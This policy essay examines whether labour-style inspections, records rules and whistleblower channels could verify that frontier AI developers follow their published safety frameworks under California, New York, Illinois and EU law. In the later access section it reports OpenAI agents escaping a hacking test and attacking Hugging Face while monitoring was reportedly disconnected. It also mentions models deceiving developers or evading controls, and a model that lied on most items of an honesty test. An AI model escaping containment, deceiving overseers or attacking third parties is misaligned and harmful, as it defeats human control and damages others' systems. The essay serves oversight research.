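# Can labour-style inspections and whistleblower channels verify that AI developers follow their published safety processes?

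## What developers have promised, and how labour law checks promises

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Since 2023 such companies have been publishing safety frameworks, which set out how they will test their models for severe risks, what safeguards they will add if the tests find any, and who in the company decides whether to release a model. These risks are unlikely to materialise but could cause very great harm. For example, a model might help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. Three American states and the European Union now have laws that turn these promises, more or less directly, into duties.

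Almost everything a developer promises in a framework happens inside the company, where outsiders cannot see it. Labour regulators have faced a similar problem for much longer, because outsiders also cannot see whether a factory owner guards a machine or limits working hours as the law requires. States responded with inspectors who may enter the factory, confidential complaints from workers, orders and fines. The question is whether similar tools could establish that an AI developer did what it promised in its framework.

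### What a safety framework contains

In its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective computing power during training, and also every three months to catch later improvements. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so this is an illustration and not a current commitment. The promise names an action and a trigger, so someone with the training records could work out whether the company kept it. Much of the text in developers' frameworks is less specific.

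California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lists ten topics that a developer's framework must cover. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, gives the full list. A developer must describe how it sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what mitigations it applies as a result, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover the developer's use of outside assessors, its protection of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) against theft and tampering, its response to safety incidents, and the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight. The remaining topics are how the framework takes in outside standards, when the developer updates it, and what internal governance ensures that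 the developer follows these processes. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident involving weapons assistance, cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or loss of control.

A second document goes with each new model, which companies usually call a system card and the American statutes call a transparency report. Large developers must use it to summarise the risk assessments they carried out under the framework, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

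The California legislature recorded in SB 53 that the major developers had already set up safety frameworks voluntarily, as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. There was a reason to let companies go first, and later to leave the drafting to them. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting leaves society exposed, a problem that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes as an evidence dilemma. The companies also hold much of the technical expertise. But because the promises were purely voluntary, a developer that quietly skipped a test risked little more than embarrassment if anyone found out.

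### How the promise became law

SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework, and makes failure to comply with that framework a violation of state law. The law does not prescribe particular tests or safeguards, so the legal duty differs from one company to the next, and a developer that promises more takes on more obligations. A developer may change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anyone checking compliance therefore has to know which version was in force on the day in question. A separate clause forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

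New York and Illinois copied most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten topics, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. The New York act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules and charges its costs to developers. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027 too, but under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the framework duty and a yearly outside audit start only on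 January 1, 2028.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks, and a Code of Practice spells out one way of doing so. The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. Signatories have had to follow the Code since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2, 2026. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

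| Law | Developers covered | What they must publish or file | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Model training above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500m annual revenue | Public framework; public report with each new model; regular summaries of internal-use risk to the state | Office of Emergency Services receives filings; only the Attorney General can sue | $1m per violation |
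| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | As California, with the framework "in detail"; ownership and contact disclosure to the state | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General can sue | $1m for a first violation, $3m for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | As California, plus disclosure to the state and a redacted audit report | Outside auditor each year from 2028; Emergency Management Agency receives filings; only the Attorney General can sue | $1m for a first violation, $3m for each later one |
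| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Model training above 10^25 operations, with exceptions either way; models on the EU market | Under the Code, framework and model report to the AI Office; public summaries only where risk management needs them | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

The law treats a breach of the framework somewhat differently in Europe than in the American states. In California, the breach is itself a violation. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists infringements of the Act and failures to cooperate with the Commission as grounds for fines, and has the Commission consider commitments under a code of practice when it sets the amount. Under that wording, the Commission would apparently have to show that, by ignoring its framework, a developer had breached one of the Act's own duties.

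The column on who checks has the least in it. SB 53 creates no inspectorate. An earlier draft required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to meet opponents' concerns and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Illinois became the first state to mandate such audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The EU's AI Office has formal powers to demand information and examine models, but Wilson Sonsini reports that it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with the developer and to use those powers only when talks do not settle a case.

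### The labour model

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, set out the standard international design for workplace enforcement in its *Labour Inspection Convention, 1947 (No. 81)*. Another copy of the treaty, the ILO's *Convention (No. 81) concerning Labour Inspection in Industry and Commerce* (1947), has an attached list of the 145 states that had ratified it by May 2016. The list includes neither the United States nor China, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. The Convention can serve as a model for overseeing those developers, but it has no legal force over them.

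The treaty requires inspectors to be public officials with secure employment, independent of changes of government and of improper outside influence. They may have no direct or indirect interest in the businesses they supervise. Governments must employ enough inspectors for the number and complexity of workplaces and rules, and must bring in technical specialists, including specialists in medicine, engineering, electricity and chemistry. A modern version would presumably add computer science.

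These officials may enter any workplace liable to inspection "freely and without previous notice at any hour of the day or night". They may question the employer or the staff, alone or before witnesses, carry out any test they think necessary, and take samples. They may also demand and copy documents, but only those that the law already requires the employer to keep, such as a factory's wage books and accident registers. SB 53 requires a developer to keep unredacted versions of what it publishes, but it imposes no general duty to keep test logs or the minutes of release decisions. An inspector with the Convention's powers could therefore question anyone at an AI developer but might have a right to see few of its documents.

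Inspectors use complaints to decide where to look. The Convention requires them to treat the source of any complaint as absolutely confidential and forbids them to tell the employer that a complaint prompted the visit. The second rule only works if inspectors also make routine visits, because otherwise the employer can infer from any visit that someone complained. The Convention does call for inspections "as often and as thoroughly as is necessary", which would include such visits. Confidentiality would be harder to protect at an AI developer, where perhaps half a dozen people know whether a particular test took place. An inspector who asks about that test narrows the field of suspects, even without mentioning a complaint.

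Secrecy is also the only protection the Convention offers people who complain. It does not ban retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other harm done to someone for reporting. Bans on retaliation come from national laws. The AI statutes of California and Illinois contain them, but New York's RAISE Act does not.

Inspectors' findings can lead to an order that the employer make changes within a set time or, where there is imminent danger to health or safety, an order that takes effect immediately. Both are subject to any appeal that national law allows. By default, violators face prompt legal proceedings without prior warning, though inspectors may warn or advise them instead. Obstructing an inspector must carry its own penalty. The inspectorate must publish a yearly report on its staff, visits, violations found and penalties imposed, so that outsiders can see whether it is doing its job.

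The three state laws follow only part of this pattern. They give insiders and the public ways to report, and they let an Attorney General seek a fine, but they do not provide for routine visits by officials or for officials who can order a developer to fix a defect on the spot. The EU comes closer on orders, since the AI Office can require a developer to reduce a risk and in serious cases can ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

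### Following the process and being safe

Process compliance means that a frontier developer did what its safety framework describes. Substantive safety means that the risk from its model is acceptably low. A developer can have either without the other. In 2023, for example, Anthropic promised to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute. A company could run those tests on time and with complete records, yet miss a dangerous capability because the tests were poor. Another company could break the same promise by skipping a round of testing on a model that turned out to be harmless.

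The new laws mostly aim at process compliance. METR reads the Illinois statute as directing the auditor to check whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, but not to assess whether the models are safe. There is a fair case for this narrower aim. Inspectors can use records and witnesses to establish whether a test took place in March, but they cannot settle from records whether a new model could help a terrorist, and competent specialists may disagree about that.

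The objection is that developers write the processes themselves, so a company with an undemanding framework can earn a clean audit every year, and some readers may mistake the result for a certificate of safety. Ziosi and colleagues, who call SB 53's design "trust but verify", want government bodies to verify companies' claims about risk and about how well their practices work, as well as whether the practices took place. The statute partly supports this, because it also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk itself.

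Labour inspection has the same gap. The Convention partly addresses it by requiring inspectors to tell those with the authority to change the rules about defects and abuses that existing law does not specifically cover. An inspector checking whether a developer follows its safety framework could likewise report that the company complied fully but that the framework missed something important. Such a report would not establish that the model was safe, but it would keep a finding of compliance from hiding flaws in the process.

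Each tool can be judged by whether it would reveal a broken promise, how soon, and to whom. Suppose a developer skips a required test in March and releases the model in April. Its transparency report might expose the omission within weeks, but the developer writes that report. A willing employee who knows could tell the Attorney General the same day. The Illinois audit comes once a year, and the developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy, so the public might wait more than a year, by which time the developer may well have replaced the model. The tools also reach different audiences. Under the EU Code, the model report goes to the AI Office before the model reaches the market, and the public may see only a summary. In California, anyone can read the framework, but the Attorney General will probably learn of the skipped test only if an insider reports it or the developer's own filings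 reveal it.

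## Turning a published commitment into something that can be checked

To find that a developer skipped a required test, an official must first show that the framework required it, which depends on the framework's wording. A commitment that outsiders can check usually states who must act, what they must do, what triggers the duty, when they must finish, and what record they must leave. If a sentence omits one of these, the official has to look for it elsewhere in the document or in company files, and the company can dispute whatever the official finds.

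### Two clauses from one framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to serve as its framework under SB 53. In one clause, the company promises to present material updates to two boards, record the changes and the reasons for them in a changelog, and publish it within 30 days. In another, it says it estimates severe risks using numbered tiers "where appropriate and practicable".

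| Part | Changelog clause | Risk-tier clause |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Legal department oversees updates; a committee of the parent foundation's board and the Irish subsidiary's board receive them | "We", with no named person or committee |
| Action | Present the update, list changes and reasons, publish them | Estimate risks using tiers |
| Trigger | A material update | Whenever it is "appropriate and practicable" |
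| Deadline | 30 days for publication; none for the boards | None |
| Record | Changelog, both versions of the text, board papers | None in the clause itself |
| Evidence of a breach | Two versions that differ materially, and no changelog on day 31 | Proof that tiers were appropriate and practicable for this model, and that nobody used them |

Anyone who saves dated copies of the framework can check most of the changelog clause from outside the company by comparing the copies, deciding whether the difference is material, and looking for the changelog. Only confirming the presentation to the boards requires access to internal papers. The weak point is that OpenAI does not define "material".

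The risk-tier clause is much harder to enforce alone, so an investigator would do better to start with related commitments. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI states without qualification that it reviews the tiers for each risk category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, and that it documents why it considers the risk acceptable. The investigator could ask for that written justification for a named model. If OpenAI never wrote one, it broke its framework, whatever "appropriate" means. If the justification explains why staff thought tiers were impracticable, a breach would be difficult to prove. If staff assigned tiers but OpenAI left them out of its public report, the dispute would be about disclosure.

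A commitment with a precise numerical limit can still be hard to check if it is unclear which models the limit covers. In August 2025 xAI committed not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, according to Gallagher's essay *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' policies.

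Compliance with other clauses depends on the order of events. OpenAI's older and more detailed safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), requires the company to "halt further development" when a model reaches the Critical level of cybersecurity capability, until it has specified adequate safeguards. In 2026 OpenAI placed its GPT-6 Astra model at that level and reported in *Path to Astra* that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections. If the 2025 wording still applied, an investigator would need to know when OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, when it specified the safeguards, and what training took place in between.

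### Two disputes over OpenAI's wording

The Midas Project made its first allegation under California's SB 53 in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a model as having High cybersecurity capability, one level below Critical. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High rating requires, among other things, safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment" against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer or working against it. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

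OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. The company had already called its framework's wording "ambiguous" in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model. It wrote that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

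The words "in conjunction with" appear in the relevant row of the 2025 framework, but in the column that describes the risk. The column that lists required safeguards contains no such condition. However, a separate table lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response to long-range autonomy, which gives OpenAI's reading some support. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary on the forum LessWrong, tied the safeguards to High cyber capability but qualified this with "probably". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, saw no ambiguity. The Midas Project's reading seems more natural, though a court could find for OpenAI.

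Records could settle much of this. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI nearly conceded the point in the system card, which said that its monitoring of internal use happened after the fact and would not be adequate for a formal report on internal deployment safeguards. An investigator would still have to show that internal use was "large-scale" and that no other safeguard met the standard. On OpenAI's reading, the crucial question is whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on proxies, but a spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. Under the framework, OpenAI documents the reports this group receives and the group's decisions and reasoning. Those records would support the company's account if they showed that the group considered autonomy before the release.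 The account would look like an afterthought if nobody mentioned autonomy until the system card was nearly finished or critics had complained.

The same clause came up again in July 2026, when experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). By then OpenAI had adopted the Frontier Governance Framework as its legal document, so breaching the older framework might no longer violate SB 53, although OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices.

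The second dispute concerned the new document. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no risk tiers in any of the document's four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident of its compliance, without explaining the missing tiers. It added that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations.

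The allegation is stronger for some categories than for others. OpenAI never defined numbered tiers for harmful manipulation, so it had none to assign. For cyber offence, the definition of Tier 3 almost exactly matches that of Critical in the older framework, and OpenAI published that Astra was Critical. Readers could therefore work out the tier, so the omission was fairly harmless, but OpenAI would find it hard to argue that assigning a tier was impracticable. The allegation is strongest for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent category and readers could not infer the missing tier from OpenAI's other assessments. Even there, OpenAI could point to the words "where appropriate and practicable" and to its description of most of these tiers as exploratory.

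No official appears to have ruled publicly on either allegation. In February the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. On September 30, the office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had demanded information about a different matter, a cyberattack by OpenAI's models on the AI platform Hugging Face, and mentioned that it was monitoring the industry's compliance with state law more broadly. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over that attack, alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, but the state sued under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

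### How much of the frameworks is precise enough

OpenAI's frameworks are among the more detailed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a developer identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Each criterion was scored from 0 to 100%, and a phrase such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

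The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, and they do not mean that an inspector could check only 18% of the promises. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that reasonable assessors could differ. Their results are more useful here for showing that the promises that matter most to the public tend to leave unclear what would trigger action and who would decide. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies used discretionary phrases for important actions such as pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision.

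Their scores also suggest that companies are vague partly by choice. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap between the median and the best practice was widest for governance, where companies can borrow from other industries, and narrowest for risk analysis, where the science is less settled. A developer may have good reason not to set a threshold for a danger nobody can yet measure, but it has less excuse for not naming who makes the decisions.

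### When the promisor rewrites the promise

A developer can also stay compliant by changing a promise before it becomes inconvenient to keep. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if a model reached a dangerous capability and the required safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 of the policy removed this unilateral commitment in February 2026.

Gallagher reports two reasons given by people at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* magazine that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". A company that pauses alone falls behind, and may not make the world safer if others build the same model a few months later. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave the less familiar reason that the threat of a costly pause had put great pressure on staff to conclude that their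 models lacked the capabilities that would trigger it. He did not believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

Karnofsky points out that a strict promise shifts the pressure from the promised action to the decision about whether that action is required. A company bound to pause at a certain level of capability may never openly break its promise, because it can keep finding that its models fall just short. An investigator should therefore spend less time on whether the company paused and more on how it decided that it did not have to, including which tests it ran, which results it discounted, and who disagreed.

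SB 53 did not prevent the change. Shortly before the law took effect, according to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and used that, instead of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as its framework under the law. The new document defines levels of risk but, in Gallagher's description, ties no binding safeguards to them. If Gallagher is right, the pause commitment was never enforceable in California. A developer may also weaken promises that are in its legal framework. Because the justification is due only within 30 days, a company could apparently relax a rule and release a model the next day, before explaining the change.

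A developer's published account of a revision may leave out much of what changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

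Eight of the revisions came with a company's account of what had changed, and they contained 392 material changes. Readers could not identify 252 of these changes (64%) from the accounts. This strict count includes 134 changes that a company mentioned only in general terms, for example by announcing that it had revised its safeguard requirements. The accounts did not mention the other 118 (30% of the 392) at all. The remaining four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of them.

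Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. By the strict measure, companies were silent about 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for instance, had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerates progress ("e.g. 2x") compared with the 2020–2024 rate. It later dropped the number and the dates, and announced that it had sharpened its capability levels.

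Anthropic's move to version 3.0 followed the pattern, even though the company explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments. Zhu found 86 material changes, of which 58 were silent by the strict measure and 27 by the lenient one. Anthropic marked up every edit in most of its other revisions, but not in this one, which was its largest. Such markup does seem to help. In the next revision, version 3.1, the markup showed all five material changes, while the company's prose summaries left two unclear.

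These percentages are approximate. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled disputed cases, while Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and the later checks, so no second person coded the documents independently. The models' codes often differed from Zhu's on whether a change was fully or only partly announced, a distinction that affects the strict rate much more than the lenient one. Splitting a document into smaller commitments also raises the rate, because general announcements then cover more separate changes. When Zhu counted whole sections, the strict rate fell to 49%. Even that would make an outside auditor's job difficult, since an auditor who starts from the current text will treat every unannounced change as the normal standard.

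The European rules are somewhat better on this point. Signatories of the Code of Practice must send the AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, so the office can compare versions. The public cannot always do this. Anthropic, for example, has withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance framework from the site that hosts it, so people can read the company's list of changes but cannot check it. Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether the change strengthens or weakens it. This would take developers little effort, and it would give an investigator the text that applied on a given day.

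### Chemical plants and drug factories

American regulators have enforced companies' own written procedures for decades. In 1992, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, adopted its process safety management standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, for plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. A refinery, for example, decides how to start up and shut down each unit, but it must write procedures for this, implement them, and certify every year that they are current and accurate. An inspector can cite the employer if the procedures lack required content or if the plant does not follow them.

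The standard also specifies in advance what evidence must exist. When a plant tests a pressure vessel or a relief valve, the employer must record the date, the tester's name, an identifier for the equipment, a description of the test and the result. The equivalent for an AI developer would be the date, the evaluator, the exact model version, the test and the score. With such a record, an inspector could establish in an afternoon whether the company ran a promised test. The standard is also stricter than SB 53 about changes. Before a plant alters its chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, it must follow a written process that covers the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and who has to authorise it.

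Drug manufacturing is an even closer precedent. Under 21 CFR 211.100, a manufacturer must follow its written production procedures, document each step at the time, and record and justify any deviation. American law treats a drug as adulterated if the company broke the manufacturing rules in making it, even if the drug itself has no defect. At the end of an inspection, investigators from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) give the company a Form 483 listing the problems they saw. In the FDA's yearly counts, one of the most frequent observations about drug makers is that the procedures of the quality unit, which approves or rejects each batch, are not written down or not fully followed.

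That ranking overstates how often companies ignore their own rules. The observation combines missing procedures with ignored ones, the FDA does not choose its inspection sites at random, and a Form 483 is not a final agency decision. But the ranking shows that officials can routinely make this kind of finding without proving that a product is dangerous.

AI developers are harder to check than drug makers because an inspector has fewer similar records to compare. A drug factory makes the same product in batch after batch, so an inspector can compare hundreds of records, and gaps stand out. A frontier developer releases a handful of important models a year and often changes its tests between them, so it could more easily argue that a particular model was a special case. The drug rule on deviations would help most here, because it requires a company to record the special case when it arises.

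### Whether legal force makes companies promise less

If a company can be fined for breaking a promise, its lawyers will want fewer and vaguer promises. There is some sign of this at Anthropic and OpenAI, which each have a detailed framework that they describe as their own approach and a second document for legal purposes. OpenAI says its legal document is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". Gallagher argues that if Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety, treats the law as an exercise in minimising its commitments, the others will follow.

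The evidence for a broader retreat is weaker. Companies were already loosening their frameworks before SB 53 took effect. In Zhu's data, 78% of the traced changes in revisions completed before 2026 weakened a commitment, compared with 72% afterwards, and there are too few revisions to read much into the difference. Anthropic's leaders cited competition and distorted judgment, not liability, as their reasons for dropping the pause. Legal force seems to have led two companies to move their detailed promises out of the law's reach, which is a problem for enforcement, but it is harder to show that it led them to promise less overall.

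In one respect, the law made OpenAI promise more. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, to deal with it through other policies. The EU Code's minimum-content rule requires signatories to address harmful manipulation and loss of control, and OpenAI's legal document a year later includes both. But in the entry on manipulation, OpenAI states little more than that its approach is exploratory. Lists of required topics, like the ten in SB 53, stop a developer from leaving out a subject but don't oblige it to commit to anything definite. New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" may give officials more to check.

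Gallagher would go further and have an expert body set the substance of the frameworks, much as the independent Financial Accounting Standards Board writes accounting rules for American companies under a federal regulator's supervision. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued instead that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that the freedom SB 53 gives developers may be a strength. Legislative outcomes so far are closer to Ball's position. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of state bills up to June 2026 by the Washington research institute CSIS, concludes that modest bills that mirror industry practice have passed while the most demanding ones have failed.

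The chemical and drug rules suggest a compromise. A legislature could leave the thresholds and tests to the developer but require every commitment to name a responsible person, a trigger, a deadline and a record. It could also require the developer to record any departure from its framework, with reasons, before releasing the model. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to produce a dated decision on whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed misalignment safeguards, signed by whoever made it. Officials could then have compared that decision with the text of the framework without guessing what the company had meant. A company could still set its thresholds too high, but vague wording would protect it less. New York's new office has the power to make rules and could try one like this from 2027.

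## Getting access to premises, records and systems

A signed and dated record of a safety decision is useful to officials only if they can see it. Labour inspectors can turn up at a workplace and ask for such records. The officials who now oversee frontier developers mostly have to write to the company, so what they learn depends a good deal on what it sends back.

### What a labour inspector may do on arrival

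Article 12 of the ILO's Convention No. 81 lets labour inspectors visit workplaces without warning. Given a day's notice, an employer could put a missing guard back on a machine or coach staff on what to say. Inspectors should normally tell the employer when they arrive, but they may skip this if it would defeat the purpose of the visit. In return for this access, Article 15 forbids inspectors to reveal manufacturing or commercial secrets they learn on duty, even after they leave the service.

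American law gives OSHA's inspectors similar powers. They may enter a workplace at reasonable times, examine the equipment and question employees privately. Tipping off an employer about an inspection without permission is a crime punishable by up to six months in prison.

In 1975 an OSHA inspector arrived at an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, and the owner, Bill Barlow, refused to let him past the customer area without a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled five to three that OSHA needs a warrant if an employer refuses entry. However, the Court made the warrant easy to get. OSHA only has to show that it chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as the accident rate in an industry, and doesn't need evidence of a violation. It can also apply without telling the employer, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

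The US Supreme Court has made an exception to the warrant requirement for a few industries with a long history of close supervision, such as liquor and firearms. AI developers would probably not qualify, since in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court counted only four such industries and declined to add hotels. It also held that a business must normally have the chance to contest a demand for its records before the state can punish it for refusing.

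None of this would stop an American state from inspecting AI developers. There are so few large developers that a plan to visit each one every year would easily count as neutral. The obstacle is that no state has yet given anyone the job of inspecting them.

### What the AI laws grant and omit

| Power | Labour inspector under the Convention | OSHA inspector | California Attorney General | EU AI Office, over models |
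|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced entry | Yes, day or night | Yes, with a warrant if the employer refuses | None in SB 53 | None in Articles 91 to 93 |
| Questioning staff | Yes, alone or before witnesses | Yes, privately | None in SB 53; general state law allows subpoenas for testimony | None; company representatives or lawyers answer |
| Documents | Those the law requires the employer to keep | Required records, and others by subpoena | Subpoenas under general state law | Anything necessary to assess compliance |
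| The product itself | Tests and samples | Measurements and samples | None in SB 53 | Model, source code, weights and hosting systems |

The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, makes surprise inspections under other laws. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports that the Commission has provisionally accused the online retailer Temu of failing to cooperate with an unannounced inspection in Ireland in December 2025 under EU rules on foreign subsidies. Legislators could have included the same power in the AI Act's articles on models, but did not.

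When EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026, one draft from the member states provided for physical inspections with access to "premises, documents, employees and data", according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. The final package strengthened the AI Office, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the change as concerning AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. An official examining ChatGPT under those provisions would still have to rely on Articles 91 to 93 for questions about the underlying model.

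The lack of a right to interview staff may matter more than the lack of a right to enter. An inspector can see an unguarded machine from a factory door, but at an AI company would see people at laptops. The visit would be useful because the inspector could talk privately with the engineer who ran a test, or who was told not to. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the company's legally authorised representatives supply the information, and its lawyers may do so for them. In California, the Attorney General can subpoena a witness under general investigative powers, but this is a formal procedure and the witness will usually have a lawyer.

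The EU has a wider power to obtain documents than a labour inspector, since Article 91 covers "any additional information" that the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission could therefore ask OpenAI for the minutes of the meeting at which its safety group discussed whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. But the request must specify what information the Commission wants, so officials have to know or guess that such minutes exist. The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, but it can't easily tell that an answer is incomplete without another source.

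SB 53 contains no equivalent. It relies on what developers publish or file, and the duty to file is narrow. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, but a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model also counts if the model uses it to get round the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model could break into another company's computers without the incident meeting either definition.

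The EU's powers to access AI models go well beyond those of a labour inspector. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when documents have not settled whether the provider complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. The AI Office must first consult the board of member states' representatives. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added detailed rules in July 2026. Officials may ask for every level of access that the company's employees have, including the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. They may also require the company to switch off logging that would show what the officials did, because a developer could otherwise see the regulator's test questions and prepare its next model for them.

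This access is better suited to judging substantive safety than process compliance. An evaluator with the weights can find out what a model can do today, but not whether the company tested it in March, who read the results, or whether anyone objected to the release. To answer those questions, the AI Office has to use its power to request documents. *Article 93* also allows the European Commission to request measures against a systemic risk where an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern.

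### Who found out about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's Office. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the FBI. OpenAI established only afterwards that its own agents were responsible, according to an August 3 letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts in other states. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly that month.

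So the victim knew before the developer did, and regulators found out later still. The letter repeats press reports that OpenAI's monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. If they are right, an inspector with no special knowledge of AI could have found the gap by asking for the monitoring logs of a few recent tests. The inspector would probably have missed the weakness in the test environment, as OpenAI's own specialists did.

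The 15 attorneys general had no inspectors to send. They asked OpenAI to stop this kind of test and to preserve 11 categories of material, including everything about how it discovered the attack, its policies for safe testing, any earlier incidents, and any concerns about safeguards. A company that destroys evidence after receiving such a letter risks penalties if the case reaches court, although the letter itself doesn't give the attorneys general any documents. The letter partly replaces a surprise visit, which is also meant to stop evidence from disappearing.

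### California's subpoenas and lawsuit

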